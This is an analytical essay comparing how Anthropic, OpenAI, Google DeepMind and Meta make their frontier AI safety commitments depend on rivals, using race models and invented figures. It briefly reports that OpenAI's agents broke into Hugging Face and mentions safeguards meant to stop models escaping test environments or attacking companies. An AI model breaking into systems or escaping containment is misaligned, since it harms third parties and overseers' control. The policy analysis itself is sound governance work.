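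In its analysis of version 3.0, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) identified a similar problem with the old exception for reckless rivals. A company that wanted to use the exception would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the danger, even if it was adding a lot.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, which seems to support Karnofsky. Under the old policy, such an announcement could have obliged the company to pause. But Anthropic was addressing investors, and misleading them would have been a legal risk, so the change of policy may not explain its openness.

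Removing the pressure also has a drawback. A threshold protects people because crossing it has serious consequences for the developer, and Anthropic made honest reporting easier partly by making less depend on the report. It could instead have kept the consequences and let someone with no stake in the result decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. That would have addressed the incentive to understate the danger, but not Karnofsky's belief that the pause itself would be a mistake.

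### A calculation with invented figures

A lone pause makes the world less safe only if it increases the risk from rivals by more than the risk it removes. Suppose that Company A's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models together add 4, for a total of 5. If A pauses, its own point disappears and its rivals' share changes by some amount, x. The new total is 4 + x, so the pause increases the total risk only if x is greater than 1.

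| How the rivals' share changes (x) | Total yearly risk after A pauses | Compared with 5% before |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 points | 5.5% | Higher |
| +1 point | 5% | The same |
| No change | 4% | Lower |
| −0.5 points | 3.5% | Lower |

Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if rivals add more risk than the pause removes. In this example, the risk from rivals would have to grow by more than a quarter. If A accounted for 3 of the 5 points, its rivals' 2 points would have to rise above 5, an increase of more than 150%. The argument becomes weaker as a company's own models become more dangerous compared with everyone else's.

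The calculation assumes that A's pause removes all the risk its models pose. This is plausible for the risk that a model escapes human control, because A can avoid that by not building the model. It is less plausible for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon may use a rival's model instead. If the pause removed only 0.2 points of risk, an x of 0.3 would be enough to make the pause harmful.

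One company's pause may increase the risk from its rivals. They may win its customers and staff and use them to build dangerous models sooner. They may also miss out on safety techniques that the company would have published. But the pause could reduce the risk from rivals if they no longer feel they have to keep up, if they decide to pause too, or if a government is persuaded to regulate.

The evidence for this argument is thin so far. Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That suggests such measures could set Anthropic back, but does not show that its rivals would become more dangerous. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its six-week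 delay. In any case, the delay was too small to reveal much about how rivals would respond to a pause. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. A longer pause would provide better evidence, especially if outsiders could see whether rivals shortened their safety tests or released models earlier.

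### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition affects caution when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, c, and the team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe for everyone.

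Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a distance d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − d. Winning this way is worth almost s − d to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking if s − d > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

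With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it can take every precaution and still win.

The same formula shows what happens if a team withdraws. The table uses an enmity of 0.5 and three teams with invented capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7.

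| Who withdraws | Lead of the best remaining team | Its safety level | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The runner-up | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The third team | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

For a leader, this example is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. When the strongest team withdraws, the two remaining teams are closely matched and cut their precautions to beat each other. But the result depends on how close they are in capability. If the third team's capability were 0.5 instead of 0.7, the leader's withdrawal would lower the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 40%.

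A runner-up has a much weaker case for staying in the race than the leader does. Its closeness pushes the leader to take risks, so its withdrawal lets the leader be more cautious, unless another team is level with the runner-up or the leader is already taking every precaution. Teams further back make no difference in this version of the model. A company that argued that pausing alone would make the world less safe would therefore need to know whether it was ahead, which can change with each new AI model.

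Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially if cutting precautions matters more than skill in winning the race. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities, because a team that doesn't know how far behind it is cannot work out how much safety it must give up to win. This is awkward for Anthropic, whose commitments require it to know how capable its rivals are. In this respect, it would be safer for companies to show one another evidence of their precautions without revealing how capable their models are, if they could separate the two.

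The model omits much of what Anthropic considers important. In it, all the teams care equally about avoiding a catastrophe, so none is careless by nature. No team learns from another's safety research or persuades a government to regulate. The race has one winner, whereas in reality several companies sell similar AI systems at once. The model shows that competition can make even cautious people take large risks, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's absence would make its rivals less careful.

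### A reason that every company can give

Anthropic is not the only company to use this reasoning. Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If every developer accepts the argument, none of them stops, and each can claim that its absence would leave AI to less responsible companies.

One reply is that developers may all be right that pausing alone would put them at a disadvantage, which is a reason to want a binding rule. But Anthropic also claims that its pause could make the world less safe, and that claim depends largely on Anthropic being more careful than the developers that would continue. Most companies cannot be more careful than most of their rivals. If a company with below-average precautions paused, the remaining developers would be more careful on average.

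GovAI agreed that the collective action problem was real and largely accepted Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy. It also thought that, by the same logic, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation than it was in early 2026. Amodei has since partly addressed this criticism by proposing federal legislation that would bind Anthropic and its rivals.

Racing can also make rivals go faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is leading others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to improve safety, which is harmful on balance if even the best safety practices are inadequate. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the problem back to OpenAI, where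 Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 before Anthropic existed. If these critics are right, a pause by Anthropic might slow its rivals down, and x would be negative.

Amodei replies that Anthropic's record, despite many mistakes, justifies the strategy overall. This is hard to check, because outsiders can often see when a rival copies a safety technique but rarely know when a rival has spent an extra billion dollars on computing out of fear of Anthropic. Any one company probably also affects the speed of the field less now that more companies have reached the frontier. Each has several other rivals to worry about, so a pause by Anthropic would relieve less of the pressure than it could have when only two or three teams were building such models.

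### A pause as a signal

A company that gives up revenue because it thinks its models are dangerous gives better evidence of sincerity than one that publishes a warning. GovAI argued that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted efforts to address the collective action problem. It did not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable and explained why it was going ahead. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

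Karnofsky has two replies. The first concerns the grey zone, in which a company lacks the evidence to convince anyone else. The second is that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, because nobody can accuse it of trying to avoid defeat. A company that stopped early and fell behind would have less to offer once governments were ready to talk.

These replies depend on the circumstances, which have changed since Karnofsky wrote in February 2026. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so a company that paused would no longer have to rely only on forecasts and laboratory tests to justify its decision. Its competitors might also be more willing to listen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for limits on AI a few hours after Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November.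 The timing does not prove that Anthropic's announcement prompted OpenAI's proposal, but neither company treated the other's caution simply as a chance to get ahead.

Amodei has only partly changed his mind. He wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that developers must slow down. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. A company could do some of this alone and would lose less than by pausing fully, but it would send a weaker signal.

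### A promise that gives way to competition

A commitment that lapses when rivals catch up offers the least protection when the race is closest, which is when teams take the fewest precautions in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. Anthropic's duty to delay while it is in the lead has the same weakness. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, but Tech Trenches wrote that it would never have to keep that pledge because at least one rival would always refuse.

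Many people had understood the original promise to be firmer. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called a promise that depends on what others do "drastically different" from an unconditional one, and argued that Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start if that was what it meant.

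Karnofsky answers that a firm promise would not have survived either. He does not believe that any frontier developer would pause for long because of a policy like this, and he thought it better to admit this early than to abandon the promise once it became hard to keep. GovAI reached a similar conclusion after considering three options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise but used the exception, or dropped it openly and explained why. GovAI preferred the last option, although it thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting anything like the Risk Reports.

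This argument is a good answer to anyone who wanted Anthropic to promise a pause of unlimited length. It is a weaker reason to avoid smaller promises whose downside is known in advance. A company could promise to wait three months in defined circumstances, which would limit its own losses and any advantage to its rivals. GovAI suggested other unconditional commitments that would be relatively little burden, such as minimum spending on the company's safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of capability.

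### Who estimates the effect of a pause

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the value of x. If it believes x is large, it can keep selling models and regard this as the responsible choice. Its executives may be sincere, but they would need unusually good evidence to be sure that this interest had not influenced their reasoning. GovAI wrote of the new policy as a whole that Anthropic would be grading its own homework. Tech Trenches pointed out that even when the company does pause, outsiders cannot check the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

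Karnofsky wants more outside review but thinks it carries risks. A reviewer with access to secret information could criticise the company unfairly, and Anthropic would find it hard to reply without revealing the secrets. Independent reviewers are also difficult to find, because many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. They can examine how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards work, which would help show how much risk a pause would remove. They are much less able to estimate x, because it depends on how OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers would respond to a pause.

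## OpenAI: safeguards that may change when a rival releases a dangerous system

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to help a careful competitor that was close to building very powerful AI. In its Preparedness Framework, the frontier safety policy it rewrote in April 2025, the company reserved the right to relax its own safeguards if a careless competitor builds or releases a dangerous system.

### The Charter's promise to stop competing

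OpenAI wrote the Charter to guide its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would agree the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

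If a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 30% chance, the typical trigger in OpenAI's Charter has been met, so OpenAI should offer the rival its help. If both have a 60% chance, it is less clear whether OpenAI should help, because the Charter's promise applies only to a project that is close to succeeding before OpenAI does. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival's values and precautions were good enough, and the Charter doesn't give a test for either.

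OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful leader could do a lot of good if OpenAI kept it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a leader can take more precautions once its closest competitor drops out. But the promise does not cover a careless leader, so OpenAI would be free to keep racing against one.

OpenAI's commitment to its promise to step aside for a safer project has become doubtful. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as one way OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 the company published new principles that left it out, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the new principles put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI and on who shares in them. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on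 his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. A promise to help one project finish first does not fit well with that view.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise. It has not said publicly that any project has triggered it.

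### What the Preparedness Framework normally requires

OpenAI introduced the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first revised it in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

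Each area has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous. OpenAI must protect such a model against theft while developing it and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open an unprecedented route to severe harm. It also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI committed to halting further development of Critical models until it had specified those safeguards.

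A rival's release can change only how much protection OpenAI requires, not whether an OpenAI model has High biological capability. The Framework compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon is still High even if five other companies already sell models that can do the same.

### The four conditions for lowering safeguards

The clause applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could significantly raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in the same capability area if it meets four conditions.

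OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system. If the rival has released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, OpenAI can put it through the tests it uses on its own models. For biological weapons, these tests cover five stages, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and OpenAI can follow them with expert testing or laboratory studies. A model that the rival offers only through its own website is harder to test, because OpenAI might mistake an effective filter for a lack of ability. OpenAI could not test an unreleased model at all, although the clause covers those too.

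OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes this condition differently. In it, the company promised to confirm that "the risk landscape has actually changed". This is a stricter test, because a dangerous model that hardly anyone can use may not change the risk much. Neither text specifies how strong the evidence must be or requires an outsider to check it.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards. This is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, and a short blog post would probably satisfy it. OpenAI does not have to name the rival, list the safeguards it has changed or publish the post before the change takes effect.

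The company must then judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would need to estimate how many would-be attackers would use its model if it relaxed the safeguards, and how much more they could do with it than with the rival's. The Framework gives no figure for a meaningful increase. For example, if the adjustment raised the yearly chance of a biological attack from 5 to 5.2 in 1,000, OpenAI could call the increase small because it is only 4% of the existing risk, or meaningful because an attack might kill thousands of people. The Framework also does not limit how often OpenAI can use the clause, so several adjustments could each look small compared with a baseline that earlier ones had helped to raise.

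Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support its claim that they are. OpenAI included this condition to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Safeguards are difficult to compare if one company has better filters and the other checks its customers' identities more carefully. The condition is weakest when the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would then be more protective. The Framework does not specify who should receive the information.

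The clause also does not specify how an adjustment would end. For example, it does not expressly require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later adds good ones.

### Who decides

The clause does not specify who would confirm a rival's actions or approve an adjustment, so OpenAI's usual procedure presumably applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can also decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, which does not require the agreement of anyone outside OpenAI.

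The staff who would do the technical work have changed since OpenAI wrote the clause. In late July 2026 the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks from its strongest models, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian article based on Financial Times reporting. OpenAI gave the team's work on biological and cyber risks to other teams. Those teams may be just as competent, but they would have to confirm that a rival's model is dangerous on top of their other work, and OpenAI no longer has a separate team for the most extreme scenarios.

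OpenAI may be able to take a rival's model into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The Framework does not attach the four conditions to this judgement, so the group could accept weaker safeguards partly because a rival had none, and OpenAI could treat this as an ordinary decision that needs no public acknowledgement. The Framework does not explain when such a decision would become an adjustment under the clause.

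### A rival releases an unprotected biological model

Suppose a rival releases an open-weight model that has no safeguards and can help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Suppose also that OpenAI is about to release a model with High capability in both biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI should be able to confirm the danger by downloading and testing the rival's model. It can acknowledge an adjustment to its safeguards in a blog post, and even a modest filter would make its own model more protective than the rival's. The decision therefore depends mostly on whether relaxing the safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

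| OpenAI's safeguard | Could OpenAI relax it under the clause? |
|---|---|
| Refusals and filters for dangerous biological requests | Yes, if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival |
| Monitoring for biological misuse, and bans for offenders | Yes, on the same terms |
| Identity checks and limits on access to biological capabilities | Yes, on the same terms |
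| Security against theft of the model's weights | Unclear for biology, but the model's High cyber capability requires the same security anyway |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | No, because the rival's release concerns a different capability area |
| Safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use | No, because OpenAI requires these for High cyber capability |
| The halt on developing models with Critical biological capability | Almost certainly not, because the rival's model is only High and a Critical one would add new dangers |
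| Capability tests and publication of the results | No, because the clause covers only safeguards |

The row on theft is unclear because OpenAI uses the word "safeguards" inconsistently. In one part of the Framework, the term includes security controls, but elsewhere OpenAI lists the two separately. If "safeguards" excludes security controls, the clause does not allow OpenAI to relax its security.

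OpenAI should keep even the filters if its model is much more capable than the rival's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon without AI, 5% with the rival's model and 12% with OpenAI's model if it has no filters. Both models would be rated High, because that level covers everything from the first threshold up to Critical. But removing the filters would clearly increase the overall risk, because a novice who switched to OpenAI's model would be more than twice as likely to succeed.

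If OpenAI's model also gave the novice a 5% chance, the company would have a better argument for relaxing its filters. The argument would not be conclusive, because some people who could not set up an open-weight model could use a chatbot on their phones. OpenAI would need evidence of how many attackers are stopped by the difficulty of setting up a model, and that evidence is scarce because few people attempt biological attacks.

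The company would still have reasons to want weaker safeguards. Filters sometimes block legitimate biologists, who might move to the unprotected model. Monitoring can also be expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system for research and training added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These concerns are reasonable, but they give OpenAI an incentive to conclude that its safeguards no longer prevent much harm.

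OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen a requirement after a rival has acted carelessly, whereas Anthropic's Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model when its rivals are behind or careful.

### Criticism of the 2025 Framework

Much of the criticism in 2025 concerned dangers that OpenAI had removed from the Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was considering only ordinary, reversible persuasion, and that future AI might be far more persuasive. He also objected that OpenAI had stopped treating "unknown unknowns" as a category of risk and would revise the Framework only after a new danger became known.

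In the Framework itself, OpenAI answered the point about persuasion by arguing that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to restrict political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations under other policies.

Because of these omissions, the clause about rivals does not apply if a rival releases a model that is dangerous mainly because it can manipulate people. OpenAI has no requirements in that area to adjust, and it could change its other policies on persuasion without meeting the four conditions.

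*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. For example, the company could have promised to keep the chance that a novice gets past its filters below a certain figure. Without such a standard, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its requirements because of a rival or had judged weaker safeguards to be sufficient. The four conditions are useful only if people can tell when OpenAI has made an adjustment.

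OpenAI's critics also worried that it tested its models too quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automated tests make sense for a company that updates its models often, but a test designed to show quickly whether OpenAI's own model needs safeguards may not be thorough enough to show that a rival's model justifies weakening them.

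### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It would have to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, and no acknowledgement is known as of early December 2026. The Safety Advisory Group could still have taken rivals' models into account less formally, in an ordinary decision.

The changes OpenAI has announced have made its safeguards stricter. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. When OpenAI released the model two days later, it said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. In November it also rated a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber,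 as Critical and gave it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI also changed its practices for Astra without changing the Framework. In 2025 the company had expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but when it announced Astra's rating, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version. It had instead described many of its new safeguards in blog posts and paused some work on Astra until that work met them.

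### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the decision to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI said the new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It planned to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. Its announcement did not mention the clause about rivals.

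The rewrite was still unfinished on 28 September. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. It wanted developers to prepare such documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release.

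No replacement for the April 2025 Framework is known as of early December, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep, change or drop the clause. The Framework presumably still applies. In May, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties, it called the Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

If OpenAI keeps the clause, it may be hard to apply to the safeguards added in 2026. Many of these stop OpenAI's own models from breaking out of test environments or attacking other companies. A rival's careless release might mean that OpenAI's biological filters prevent less misuse, but it would not make an attack by OpenAI's agents less harmful. Relaxing the controls on those agents would probably still add to the overall risk.

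OpenAI would also need to know more about its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it acknowledged that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, and it called for shared standards. Without that knowledge, OpenAI often won't be able to confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards or show that its own are more protective.

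## Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers: protection that depends on the rest of the industry

Google DeepMind once reserved the right to make its whole frontier safety policy depend on what other developers did. It dropped that reservation in September 2025, but in the same revision it began to consider rivals' models when deciding whether one of its own was safe enough to release. Meta, by contrast, has largely given up a test under which it could discount dangers that other models already posed. xAI's current policy contains no comparison with rivals. In late 2025, outside lists of published policies included none from the French company Mistral or the main Chinese developers.

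### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, now cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. For each one, the company recommends a level of security against theft and decides case by case what other safeguards a model needs before release.

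Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, warning that they do society much less good if only one developer adopts them. It added that the company's own adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this condition applied to testing models for dangerous abilities as well as to protecting them. The company did not specify which organisations mattered or how many would have to fall short.

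That clause is missing from versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1 was still the newest on the company's *Frontier safety* web page in late July, and no later version is known as of early December. Both versions keep the observation that certain safeguards are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", but neither makes the policy conditional on such adoption.

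Google DeepMind's tests for whether a model's risk is acceptable still refer to its rivals, so the protection it promises may still depend on what they do.

| Question | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Does adopting the policy depend on other developers? | It may | No such condition |
| Do rivals' models count in deciding whether a release is safe enough? | Not mentioned | Yes, for misuse: similar public models with few safeguards suggest that a release adds little risk |
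| When may the company lower the security it recommends? | For example, when similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | For example, when similar public models have weaker security |
| Can security below the recommended level be enough? | No separate test | Yes, for example if it matches or exceeds the security of similar models |

Under version 2.0, the company weighed factors such as how likely misuse was and how much harm it would do. Since version 3.0, it may also consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. The company reasons in version 3.1 that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

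The change to the security recommendations is less obvious. The old comparison required some evidence that similar models had been harmless so far, while the new one requires only that other developers secure such models poorly. Poor security elsewhere may make extra security less useful, but it is not evidence that the models are safe.

### What Google DeepMind has and has not promised

Suppose that Google DeepMind's newest model crosses the threshold for biological weapons. Version 3.1 recommends Security Level 2+ for such a model, which is the second of RAND's five levels with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Suppose also that one rival protects an equally capable model at level 3 and another protects one at level 1. Google DeepMind may accept security that is at least equal to "the level of security applied to other models", but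 it doesn't specify whether that means the best-protected model, the worst or something in between, so on the loosest reading level 1 would be enough. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind would also struggle to find out how secretive rivals protect their models.

Comparison with rivals can lower Google DeepMind's security but not raise it. If every rival moved to level 4, the company could still satisfy its policy with security at the level it recommends. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower.

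Two features of the Framework limit how far a careless rival can weaken Google's protections. The thresholds for misuse are set relative to a world without generative AI, so a model does not fall back below a threshold because a competitor has released something similar. For models that can accelerate AI research, the factors the company lists that could justify weaker deployment safeguards are how well its safeguards work, how the model tends to behave and how serious past incidents were. Rivals' models are not on the list, which makes sense because a badly behaved model at another company does not make Google's less harmful. However, the exception for matching others' security does apply to these models.

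Dropping the "may depend" clause therefore had a modest effect. Google DeepMind can no longer cite the clause to justify abandoning the whole Framework if other developers have nothing similar. It has also said that it will release a model that has passed a threshold to the general public only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. But it has not promised to keep any particular safeguard if its rivals lack a similar one, and it expects the Framework to "evolve substantially".

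In version 2.0, the company also wrote that it might put deployment or further development on hold if adequate safeguards were not available. It left that sentence out of later versions, although refusing to approve a release has much the same result for deployment. Version 3.1 is slightly firmer than 3.0 in one respect. The company no longer introduces its tests for acceptable risk with the words "for example", so a model now seems to have to pass them.

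It is less clear who applies the tests. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve its response to a dangerous model, but version 3.1 refers only to the "appropriate governance function". A newsletter review, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but called the governance section thin and found little external accountability.

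Google DeepMind also does not have to announce that a rival's model influenced its decision. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any adjustment it makes under its clause about rivals, and Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Trust when marginal risk plays a major role. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model past a threshold poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", but a company that considers its marginal risk low might decide that its model does not meet this condition.

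### Why theft is a special case

Google DeepMind's argument that protection depends on the whole industry is firmest on the theft of model weights. A thief who has a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards and run it in private, where the developer cannot monitor or ban anyone. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls security a "collective-action problem", because one developer's protection is worth much less to society if the others do not match it.

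In an example with invented figures, five developers have equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five models stay safe is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one is stolen is about 67%. Strong security in this example would cut a company's own chance of theft from 20% to 2%.

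| Companies with strong security | Chance that thieves get at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| One | 60% |
| Four | 26% |
| All five | 10% |

A company that acts alone pays the full cost of strong security but lowers society's risk by only 7 percentage points. If thieves choose the easiest target, as rational thieves would, the company lowers the risk even less. When all five developers act, the risk falls by 57 points. The figures also suggest that an incomplete agreement could be worthwhile, since binding four of the five would remove most of the risk.

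Google DeepMind warns that the strictest levels of security may slow innovation, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives a practical reason. For the most dangerous models, Meta would have to restrict access to the weights so tightly that the restrictions would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which requires many employees to work with the model.

Google DeepMind recommends RAND's fourth security level for only one threshold, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The company says the whole field must adopt this level. It fears that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly build something far more dangerous.

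But the argument about the rest of the industry may also be weakest here. For a while, thieves will be able to steal that ability only from the first developer to build such a model, so strong security at that company would cut society's risk from 20% to 2% without anyone else's help. The proviso makes more sense once several companies have caught up. Developers also have a commercial reason to guard their weights, which cost a great deal to produce.

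### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In its first policy, from February 2025, Meta took other models into account in a different way. In version 1.1 of that policy, it set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the attacks it had identified. Meta would stop development if a model reached the highest threshold and the company could not reduce the danger.

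Meta now defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". By that definition, a model is hardly essential to an attack if the attacker could do just as well with a competitor's. If two companies finished equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model would uniquely enable an attack, because the other exists. Both companies could release their models under such a test, although attackers would have neither if both companies withheld them.

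The original policy also had a narrower scope. According to the change log in Meta's current framework, it covered only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. A model that only matched a rival's might therefore have fallen outside the policy.

Meta replaced most of this in April 2026. A model now crosses the High threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to an attack, meaning it would be "a material factor". Two equally capable models can both be material factors, so Meta no longer has an obvious excuse when a rival releases a similar model. The policy also covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and any model likely to match one Meta has already judged dangerous.

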